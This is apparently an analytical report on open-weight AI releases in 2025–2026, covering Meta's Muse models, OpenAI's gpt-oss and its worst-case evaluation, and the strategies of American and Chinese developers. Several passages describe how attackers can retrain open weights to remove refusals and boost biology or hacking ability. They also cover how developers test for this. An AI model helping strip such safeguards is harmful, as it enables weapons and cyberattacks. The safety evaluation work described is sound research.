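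In July, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, another closed model. In the accompanying evaluation report, Meta (2026) again placed the model at the high-risk threshold before safeguards.

### The return to open weights

On August 10, 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, with open weights and a permissive licence. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta also promised to release an open version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Axios had already reported in April, the month Muse Spark launched as a closed model, that Meta planned to resume open releases.

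In an essay published the same day, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg returned to the 2024 argument about power and rejected the view that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, he thinks broad access to powerful AI can help with cybersecurity, but wants governments and other institutions to coordinate on biological risks.

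Meta kept its promise on October 15, about two months after Muse Spark 1.2 came out. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta announced a model with 816 billion weights. Three days earlier it had launched a better model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang gave security and performance as the reasons.

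| Release in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | closed |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | closed |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | closed at first |
| August | Muse Glimmer | open |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | closed at launch |
| October | Muse Wonder | closed |
| October | Muse Spark Open (from Muse Spark 1.2) | open |

When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3, it would not say whether it planned to open that model too (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

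Muse Spark Open was a near-frontier model. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks it above the Chinese model GLM-5.2 but below two others, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. In July, CAISI had put GLM-5.2 about six months behind the public frontier, so a somewhat better model would have been at most nine or ten months behind in mid-October. Lambert ranks Muse Wonder much higher, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks.

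Before publishing the weights, Meta gave the model additional safety training so that it would resist misuse without the protections on Meta's servers. Lambert thinks this training lowered the model's score on a common capability index by only about one point. Meta said the model met its framework's thresholds for release, and published some results with the weights. The full evaluation report was to follow.

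Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, writes that the licence requires a company selling the model as a hosted service to get a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million over twelve months, but Lambert gives the limit as $20 million a month. The licence also bans military uses, as Meta's earlier one did.

### Which explanation fits the timing

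Safety concerns explain the closed launch of Muse Spark better than they explain why Meta began moving away from open models. When Zuckerberg wrote about being careful in July 2025, Meta's newest models were the disappointing Llama 4 series. Meta had published no evidence that those models were dangerous, and the first high-risk rating came nine months later. His caution may still have been sincere, since it concerned systems that Meta hoped to build.

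The October 2026 release is also hard to explain on safety grounds alone. Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 had both reached the high-risk threshold before safeguards, and their successor was probably at least as capable. Meta's main change was to train the successor to refuse more reliably, but people can remove refusals from open weights. If Meta kept Muse Spark closed because it could not contain the model's dangerous abilities once people downloaded it, more refusal training was a weak reason to publish the successor.

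Llama 4's poor reception mattered mainly because it led Meta to spend heavily on a model good enough to sell. This fits the timing well, since the models came out in April 2025, the reorganisation followed in June, and Zuckerberg stated his new position on open release in July. A weak model is not in itself a reason to stop publishing weights, because a company loses few sales by giving away something few people would pay for, and free release may be the best way to get anyone to use it.

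A Bloomberg article, reprinted as The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision*, reports that Meta began to favour models it could keep proprietary and charge for. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people, but also an auction in which users can pay for more computing power. These plans make it harder for Meta to claim that open release doesn't affect its revenue.

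The cost of training is a weaker explanation on its own. In 2024 Zuckerberg was willing to publish a $10 billion model, and Meta's new methods reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Cost matters more alongside the plan to charge users, because Meta has more reason to look for income after spending billions on researchers and data centres.

Meta may also have disliked helping rivals who built on its weights, though stopping others from learning from its models seems unlikely to have been its main reason for closing them. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reports that Zuckerberg defended distillation and argued for protecting the freedom to learn from anything one can observe. That position would make more sense for a company that hoped to learn from stronger rivals. The licence for Muse Spark Open likewise puts its main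 financial restriction on companies that resell the model.

Meta's retreat from open releases coincided with a change of leadership, but the new leaders later published Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open. Zuckerberg said Meta could resume open releases now that its new laboratory was up and running, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. Rebuilding may therefore explain some of the gap, but it would not explain why Muse Spark, which was ready in April, stayed closed.

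On this evidence, Meta probably began moving away from open models because it wanted a competitive model it could sell. The safety findings then gave it another reason to keep Muse Spark closed, but that reason wasn't strong enough to keep the model's successor closed for long.

### How to tell a safety motive from a commercial one

The two motives usually lead to the same decision. A company's best model tends to be both its most dangerous and its most valuable, so either motive would have kept Muse Wonder closed. Both also weaken when a rival publishes an equally good model, because another release then adds less danger and customers will pay less for access. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were already free to download when Meta published Muse Spark Open, so keeping it closed would have done little to prevent misuse or protect sales.

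The most useful evidence would come from a model that Meta had a strong reason to withhold under only one of the two motives. Suppose Meta removed the knowledge most useful for biological weapons from Muse Wonder, and tests showed that outsiders could not easily train it back in. Meta would then have much less reason to withhold the model if it were worried mainly about weapons, but almost as much reason as before if it were worried mainly about sales. Meta has not published such a version.

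Tests of the model without its refusals, like those OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss, would also help. If Meta found that Muse Spark Open stayed below the high-risk threshold after determined attackers had retrained it, publishing it would fit a safety policy. Meta mentioned extra safety training and strong safeguards in its announcement but described no such test.

Records of Meta's decisions would be better still, especially if they showed whether it chose to keep Muse Spark closed before or after seeing the biology results, but outsiders do not have them. They may learn more because, according to Axios, Zuckerberg has said that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether models meet them. If the board blocked a release that managers wanted for business reasons, that would be strong evidence that Meta was deciding releases on safety grounds.

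### What follows for other developers

Zuckerberg argued for open release as publicly as anyone in the industry, then qualified that commitment about a year later. A year after that, Meta was publishing weights again. A company's stated policy on openness is weak evidence of what it will do with its next model, whether the policy favors open or closed release. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) treats the return to open weights as another attempt to rescue a struggling strategy, which suggests that Meta could change course again if its position improved.

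By October 2026, Meta had settled on selling its best model and publishing an older one. For people who rely on open weights, this is much less serious than Meta ending its releases completely. They got Muse Spark 1.2 about two months late and with a more restrictive licence, and in the meantime they could use Chinese models that had overtaken Llama.

Meta's choices are a poor guide to what companies that earn money differently will do. Advertising pays for Meta's research whether or not Meta publishes anything, so it can change course without losing much. Amazon rents out computers and earns money when customers run open models on them. A young company with no famous products may need free releases to attract any users at all. Companies like these could lose more by closing their models than Meta did.

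The case also doesn't show what a company would do with a much more dangerous model. Meta rated Muse Spark "high", which allowed it to launch the model once it had added safeguards. It has not reported any model at the critical level, where its 2025 framework required it to stop development, so nobody yet knows whether it would follow that rule.

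## OpenAI's gpt-oss and other American open releases

More than a year earlier, OpenAI had settled on an arrangement much like Meta's. After publishing the weights of GPT-2, it had kept its leading language models closed, starting with GPT-3 in 2020. On August 5, 2025, it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Both were weaker than the best model it was selling. Before releasing them, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger one.

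### Why OpenAI published weights again

The larger model has 117 billion weights and fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one has 21 billion and needs only 16 gigabytes, which many personal computers have. Both carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them, with no revenue limit like the one Meta later set. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of chip time. At a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, that would cost about $4 million to $6 million, a small sum for a company whose chatbot had 700 million weekly users.

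OpenAI's stated reasons for releasing gpt-oss were mostly about customers. Willison (2025) quotes Brad Lightcap, then its chief operating officer, who said that startups and developers wanted to train models for their own tasks, run them on their own machines and keep full control of their data. OpenAI added in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) that open models help smaller organisations and emerging markets that can't afford closed ones, and that it wanted the world to build on American models.

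Competition probably mattered too. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, and in February OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told Reddit users that the company had been on the "wrong side of history" about open source, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns to open source roots with new models* (2025) recounts. heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* also presents the release as an answer to China.

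In October 2022, years before gpt-oss, Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He expected this to discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and to make it harder for new companies to raise money. The email became public in Musk v. Altman and is quoted in Willison (2026). GPT-3 was already more than two years old, so OpenAI would have given up little. The email shows that Altman saw commercial value in giving away a model well behind the company's best, though it doesn't prove that he reasoned the same way about gpt-oss.

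Altman promised the new model in March 2025. OpenAI first delayed the release until later in the summer, saying its researchers had found "something amazing" (Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*). In July it postponed the release indefinitely over security concerns, then published the weights a few weeks later.

On OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, a small closed model from April 2025, in reasoning and coding, but was further from o3, a stronger closed model released at the same time. On a knowledge test in 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b averaged 81.3%, o4-mini 85.2% and o3 88.8%. The open model was therefore a little under four months behind, and two days after its release OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was better than all three. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, notes that the company kept its most valuable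 technology to itself.

### Testing for the worst case

Before gpt-oss, developers had usually judged the danger of an open release by how often the model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI point out that this measures the model as published, while a determined attacker can retrain it. They therefore made the most dangerous versions of gpt-oss-120b that they could, one for biology and one for hacking. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. That is a large budget for an attacker, since the model's whole training run may have cost only a few times as much.

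For biology, OpenAI compared its version with o3 and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Most of the tests used harmless laboratory problems that call for the same skills as weapons work. OpenAI also compared the models with human scientists.

| Biology test | Human score for comparison | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in published lab procedures | 42% (median expert) | all below it |
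| Finding faults in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (expert at the 80th percentile) | all below it |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (expert at the 80th percentile) | all above it |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | all above it |

The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of hands-on knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model when both could search the web. It was generally the most capable open model in biology, but usually by a small margin.

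On hacking, the researchers compared their version only with o3. It scored 3 percentage points lower on professional-level puzzles. None of the models could break into any of five simulated networks without help. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but defenders of a live system would probably notice.

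The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early on promising approaches, problems that had little to do with hacking. The result was reassuring in August 2025 but a poor guide to later models, because developers were working hard to fix these weaknesses in order to sell better assistants.

OpenAI had also removed some hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. The cut made little difference, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. A developer who wanted to make a model safe to publish by limiting its knowledge would need to remove much more data.

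### The rule and its reviewers

OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss on two questions. The first was whether attackers could retrain the model to reach the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the retrained model stayed below High. OpenAI also concluded that at least one existing open model came close to the retrained model on most of the biology tests.

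The answer to the second question depended partly on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, but Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the tests, and both were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished a month or two earlier, before those releases, the same model would have looked like a larger step and its release would have been harder to justify.

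The outside reviewers of the method were SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They read an early draft, saw unpublished details of the training and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as urgent. Among other changes, OpenAI trained the model harder on finding faults in lab procedures, added a test whose answers were not online and replaced an outdated virology test.

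OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations:

- Reviewers wanted every test to give the model several tries and keep the best answer. OpenAI had done this for some tests and expected little gain from the rest.
- They wanted to drop the test on published lab procedures from the thresholds, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI thought that this would leave a major gap.
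- They asked how much an open model could add by answering questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse the harmless questions in its tests, so the comparison would reveal little.

The last of these matters most for marginal risk. Closed models are more capable, but someone planning an attack can't count on their help, and an open model might be useful because it would provide that help. OpenAI's reply is fair but limited, and it also shows that tests built from harmless questions can't measure this effect.

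Some of the study's other weaknesses overstate the danger of gpt-oss, and others understate it. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But they used a fairly small set of training material and simple tools. Attackers can keep the weights for years and apply new methods as they appear, so a test from 2025 can't set a lasting upper limit on what the model can do.

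### What the rule implies once rivals pass the threshold

For gpt-oss, both answers favoured release, so OpenAI didn't have to decide what to do if they conflicted. They will conflict when rivals publish models above the High threshold, because another model at the rivals' level would add little danger but still exceed the threshold.

The rule could require a model to pass both tests (the strict reading) or only one (the loose reading). Suppose High is 100 on a scale of dangerous ability, and a release adds "little" if it scores at most 3 points above the best open model.

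| Level of the best open model | Most capable model OpenAI could publish, strict reading | Most capable model OpenAI could publish, loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 93 | just under 100 |
| 110 | just under 100 | 113 |

On the strict reading, OpenAI's open models would have to stay below 100 however capable other open models became. They would stop being near-frontier about a year after closed models passed that level. On the loose reading, the threshold would stop mattering as soon as one developer crossed it, so the least cautious developer would in effect set the limit for everyone. Five developers who each added 3 points in turn would raise the best open model from 110 to 125 without any of them making a significant step.

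Wallace and colleagues seem to favour the strict reading. They share Özcan and colleagues' worry that many small steps could add up, so they say developers should consider the absolute danger as well as the added danger. OpenAI also compared its model with other open models as an extra check, after it had already found the model to be below High.

The conflict has probably arrived. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. CAISI later rated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro about equal in general ability to GPT-5, which came out after ChatGPT Agent. If skill in biology has risen with general ability, then since April 2026 anyone has been able to download a model about as skilled in biology as ChatGPT Agent.

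A developer that followed the strict rule in this situation would lose users, while its rivals' models would remain available. Its restraint could still do some good because, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, test scores don't measure how easy a model is to use. gpt-oss-120b runs on one chip, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights and needs many. Two models with the same score can therefore give very different numbers of people access to a dangerous ability.

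To keep publishing better models under the strict rule, OpenAI would need models that resist retraining for dangerous tasks. Wallace and colleagues call for research on how to build them and for stronger defences against biological and cyber attacks. They expect even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

### After gpt-oss

OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to gpt-oss. Its website lists no open-weight model among its releases from July to early November 2026, and gpt-oss is OpenAI's only entry in the timeline of important open models that Lambert showed to students in October (*Open Language Models*, 2026). In August 2026 OpenAI was still using gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate the speed of its new chip (OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*).

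OpenAI's closed models improved quickly. In September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this rating means the model, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Thirteen months earlier, no model that OpenAI tested could get through a simulated network unaided.

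gpt-oss stopped counting as near-frontier in about April 2026, a year after o4-mini came out. By December it matched what closed models could do 20 months before. The strict rule would explain why OpenAI didn't replace it, since a competitive successor might well be above High. A commercial explanation fits equally well, because a better free model would compete with the cheaper models that OpenAI sells.

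### Other American developers

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, had the leading American open model for part of 2026. In June it released Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has about 550 billion weights. The model scored 48 on Artificial Analysis's index at the time, above Google's Gemma 4 31B (39) and gpt-oss-120b (33) but below Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (54) (OODA Loop's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model*). It also ranked below DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*.

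Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, *Open-Source Speed Demon* reports. It can earn the money back by selling hardware. theCUBE Research's *Jensen Just Made the Ammunition Free* compares the company to a gun seller who wants ammunition to be free, because Nvidia doesn't depend on selling models and every open model a business installs needs chips to run on.

Google had released Gemma 4 by early April 2026. Its largest version has 31 billion weights, small enough to run on a powerful home computer, and like gpt-oss it has an Apache 2.0 licence (Intelligibberish's *Open-Weight LLM Showdown Week 10* (2026)). Google funds Gemma from a business that also sells the much stronger Gemini models.

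Reflection AI, a New York company founded in 2024 by two former Google DeepMind researchers, has no older business to fund its models. It raised $2 billion two months after gpt-oss came out, according to State of AI, and its chief executive valued it at $25 billion in April 2026. Nvidia is among its backers, and Reflection has agreed to supply models to the US Departments of Energy and War (Nusca (2026), in *The U.S. has a new horse in the race*). Its chief executive argues that customers can own an AI model only if it is open (Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*).

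Reflection published the weights of Beam, its first model, on October 16, 2026, the day after Meta released Muse Spark Open. Beam has 501 billion parameters and scored about the same as GLM-5.2 in Reflection's own tests. Neither American model matched the best Chinese ones on a common test of command-line work, so Reflection is selling Beam on its low cost per finished task (Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Reflection also published the recipes for the later stages of Beam's training, so other developers can copy some of its methods as well as the model (Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*).

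Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling in July 2026, an open-weight model meant for customers to adapt heavily (Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026)). The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is the most open of these developers. It publishes the training data and code of its OLMo models as well as the weights, so that researchers can reproduce them. The OLMo models don't compete with the strongest open models. Amazon's Ergo has since overtaken them all.

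| Model and number of weights | Weights published | Approximate lag at release | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (117 billion) | August 2025 | 4 months | OpenAI, from sales of closed models |
| Gemma 4 31B (31 billion) | by early April 2026 | over 8 months | Google |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (about 550 billion) | June 2026 | over 10 months | Nvidia, from chip sales |
| Beam (501 billion) | October 2026 | 9 to 10 months | investors |
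| Ergo | December 2026 | 6 months | Amazon |

These lags come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable. The figure for gpt-oss relies on OpenAI's own benchmarks, which probably overstate its performance. Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra both scored below DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI rated about equal to GPT-5, released in August 2025, so both must have been further behind than the time since GPT-5's release. The figure for Beam assumes that it is as good as GLM-5.2, which CAISI put six months behind in July.

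The table suggests that American open models nearly fell out of near-frontier range in the summer of 2026. Nemotron 3 Ultra was probably the best American open model until October, and by August it would have been more than a year behind. Muse Spark Open and Beam reversed this, and Lambert estimates that they cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models roughly in half.

### A deliberate distance, for some

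OpenAI and Google, like Meta, deliberately publish weaker models than the ones they sell. All three had much better models when they released their open weights. One way to maintain this gap is to keep the open models small. A model that fits on one chip is useful to people who want to run it at home, but is unlikely to replace a company's most expensive product. Neither OpenAI nor Google signed the July 2026 industry letter supporting open weights, although both publish them.

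The gap between these companies' open models and their best closed ones serves both safety and sales, and the record doesn't show which matters more. A company that earns its money from closed models has little reason to release the weights of its best one, even if it considers the model safe.

Nvidia and Reflection are behind for a different reason. Neither has built a model that matches the frontier, though both would gain from publishing one. A better Nemotron would help Nvidia sell chips, and a better Beam would help Reflection win customers from Chinese developers. If either caught up, the American pattern could change quickly. But catching up is hard to fund, since Nvidia's planned spending averages $5.2 billion a year, about a twelfth of Anthropic's annualised revenue in 2026.

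American developers can also attract users without catching up. Lambert finds that people adopt Western open-weight models far more readily than Chinese ones of the same size and ability, even though the Chinese models usually come out first. An American company can therefore release a model that is months old and still find many users. But American companies have rarely led. Lambert writes that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

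## Why Chinese developers have kept releasing their strong models

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have mostly published their best models, whereas the leading American companies sell stronger models than the ones they give away. In August 2026 Alibaba, which had kept its largest models closed, said it would publish one too. But Chinese developers' terms got stricter during 2026. Some now sell access to a model before publishing its weights, and some require large cloud companies to sign a separate agreement.

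### The record from R1 to December 2026

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek (2026) lists eleven more models and updates up to October 17, 2026. The longest gap between releases was just under five months, before V4 came out in April 2026.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). This design, a mixture of experts, makes a model cheaper to run than its size suggests. DeepSeek published the weights on launch day and described V4 Pro as a rival to the best closed models, though CAISI's tests put it about eight months behind. In September DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which has nearly twice as many weights as V4-Flash. Early outside tests suggested good value for money more than a clear lead in ability (Franzen 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*).

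Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026. It wrote on the Kimi website that its models had been the largest open ones for nine of the past twelve months, but acknowledged that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were still better overall. Its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the same size and had more training in coding and long tasks, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

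Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion weights and scored about as well as Claude Fable 5 on the company's own benchmarks. On Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, it ranked highest among Chinese models for text but below several of Anthropic's models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026).

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published its weights two weeks later. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), CAISI found that GLM-5.3 had the best cyber skills of any open-weight model it had tested, and put the model about four months behind the American frontier.

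| Model | Launch (2026) | Weights published | Number of weights | Compared with closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 24 | same day | 1.6 trillion | 8 months behind (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3 | mid-July | July 27 | 2.8 trillion | behind the best two (Moonshot) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 3 | planned for the following week | 2.4 trillion | close to Claude Fable 5 (Alibaba) |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14 | late August | – | 4 months behind on cyber (CAISI) |
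| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | September 10 | same day | 552 billion | good value, no clear lead (Franzen) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | by early November | November 4 | 2.8 trillion | 2 months behind (Raschka) |

New companies have also joined the leaders. On October 20, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the phone maker Xiaomi, had the highest score of any open model on Artificial Analysis's ranking (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*). Two weeks later, Moonshot published K3.1 Pro. With several companies this close together, no single company could have ended strong Chinese releases by stopping its own.

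### Closed flagships and delayed weights

Alibaba published many smaller Qwen models while keeping its best ones closed. In September 2025 it was among the first Chinese companies to launch a model with more than a trillion weights, Qwen-3-Max-Preview. Qwen3.8 was to be the first open flagship in the series, according to *阿里发布2.4万亿参数大模型Qwen3.8 企业级Agent“千问办公”公测* (2026), a report by the Chinese news organisation Caixin. Alibaba therefore followed the same policy as Google for most of the period, and moved towards openness in the summer when other developers were adding restrictions.

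The delays between launching a model and releasing its weights have been short so far. Moonshot published K3's weights about ten days after launch, and said it was using the time to help hosting companies (firms that run a model on their own computers and sell access to it) get the technical details right. K3.1 Pro was still a rumour on October 20, so its weights came at most 15 days after customers could first use it.

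Z.ai gave a different reason for holding back the weights of GLM-5.4, which it launched on November 23. It promised to publish them responsibly once it had finished "safety hardening" (Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026)). It also delayed general API access until it had completed a safety assessment, and offered the model only through its coding subscription and several coding tools (第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026)). A company trying only to protect its sales would have had little reason to restrict its own paid service, so the API delay is some evidence of real concern about safety. In December, DeepSeek also set conditions for publishing its models' weights.

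### Who may sell the models

Several developers now restrict what other businesses can do with their weights. The table draws on *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了*, an August 2026 article from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

| Model | Month (2026) | Who needs a separate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | April | anyone using it commercially |
| MiniMax M3 | June | companies earning over $20 million a year from products that use it |
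| Kimi K3 | July | hosting companies with total revenue over $20 million in 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August | hosting companies and makers of AI work assistants with total revenue over $50 million |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August | any hosting company or maker of AI work assistants |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August | nobody (Apache 2.0 licence) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, updated | August | nobody (MIT licence) |
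| GLM-5.3-Flash | August | nobody (MIT licence) |

Moonshot's limit applies to a hosting company's total revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, however little comes from Kimi. A start-up that earned $19 million a year entirely from selling access to K3 would not need an agreement, but a cloud company with $10 billion in sales would need one before serving its first K3 customer. Companies that run K3 only for their own staff are exempt.

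Alibaba's terms also protect a second business, AI work assistants, which they define as tools for programming and office work, with Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. Other developers can build a translation or shopping app on Qwen3.8-Max without an agreement with Alibaba, but a large company needs one before using the model to compete with Qoder.

Commercial terms do not explain every restriction. MiniMax excluded the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea from the licence for its video model H3. A company representative attributed the American exclusion to a copyright lawsuit by Hollywood studios, and MiniMax said the rules in the other places were still changing. Organisations there can apply for permission individually. MiniMax can enforce such a limit against a business that operates openly, but has little power over someone who downloads the model privately.

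These licences restrict commercial use much more than access. Someone planning a cyberattack can still download Kimi K3, regardless of its terms for cloud companies.

### Borrowing other companies' computers

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it launched K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, links the pause to China's shortage of AI chips. Publishing the weights let K3 spread far beyond Moonshot's own computers (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Because Moonshot was already turning customers away, it had fewer sales to lose to others hosting K3 than a company with spare chips would have had.

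Within weeks, at least about ten outside companies were offering K3. Several, including Together AI and DigitalOcean, ran it on their own chips, so Moonshot did not have to pay for each request. *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet Tencent Tech (腾讯科技), describes this as a cheaper way to expand abroad than building a worldwide network of data centres. 第一财经 reported in October that Amazon's cloud service had also added GLM-5.3 and agreed to share revenue with Z.ai based on usage, so Z.ai does not have to build a full overseas sales network.

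Open weights also reduce the trust a foreign customer needs to place in a Chinese company. Together AI runs Kimi on machines in the United States, so an American business can use it without sending data to China. The customer still has to trust the model, which could write unsafe code or give slanted answers wherever it runs.

American policy may also have made downloadable models more attractive. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended worldwide access to its Mythos and Fable models in June 2026 after the US government imposed export controls. A foreign company that had built a product on one of those models might prefer weights that nobody can withdraw. By late July, Chinese open-weight models were gaining enough users overseas that people in Silicon Valley were debating whether to ban them, according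 to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source* (Feng, 2026).

### Reputation, the state and other open models

Moonshot said it published K3 to support open-weight models in general and make them easier to deploy and build on (凤凰网科技's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026)). At the same time, it released a technical report and three of the tools used to train the model. Sharing this work helps a company build a reputation among researchers and probably makes them easier to hire, though it makes little sense as a way to sell one model because it also helps competitors.

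The Chinese government has its own reasons to like open releases. Huawei announced that K3.1 Pro could run on its Ascend chips, and each strong model that runs on them makes Chinese hardware more useful. In October, the government also proposed exempting technology that is already public as open source from new export controls. This suggests that officials tolerate open releases and perhaps favour them, but Moonshot's chip shortage and overseas sales would give it enough reason to publish without official encouragement.

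MiniMax has loosened its licence under pressure from other open models. Its April licence banned all commercial use without written permission. Two months later it let smaller businesses use M3 if they displayed its name and sent a notice, and some users thanked the company for listening to their complaints. When a similar model is available under the MIT licence, a restrictive licence gives developers a reason to switch. Alibaba had already loosened its own terms to attract developers. In 2023 it required services with more than 100 million monthly users to apply for a licence, but it later adopted Apache 2.0 for many models.

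### Whether free weights pay for training

As a listed company, Z.ai provides the clearest figures. Almost three-quarters of its 2025 revenue of 724 million yuan came from installing models on customers' own machines, so businesses will evidently pay for this work even when the weights are free. The rest came from cloud access, where revenue nearly tripled in a year.

In the first quarter of 2026, Z.ai raised its prices for cloud access by 83%, and usage still grew by 400%. Annualised revenue from the service reached 1.7 billion yuan (about $250 million). Publishing weights didn't prevent Z.ai from charging more, even though customers could have downloaded many of its models and run them elsewhere. But its July valuation of about $65 billion was more than 250 times that revenue, so the company still depends heavily on investors' confidence.

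DeepSeek has also raised the price of running its models while still giving the weights away. On August 13, the day it published the updated V4 Pro, it raised the peak price of the model's output from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens. In leaked notes from a meeting with investors, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that DeepSeek set its prices to recover its costs in ten months and that outside hosts could not match those costs. He thought few companies would have the will and the staff to run such a large model as efficiently, even with the weights.

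In October, DeepSeek then gave away part of that advantage by publishing DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models. Brand and Lambert cite estimates that DeepSeek earns a gross margin of up to 90% with this software. Gross margin excludes training costs, so even 90% would not show that sales pay for the next model. Brand and Lambert expect hosting companies to adopt DeepInfer quickly. A company focused only on its profit from selling access would have kept it secret. DeepSeek may care more about how widely people use its models, or believe that its skill at running them matters more than the software.

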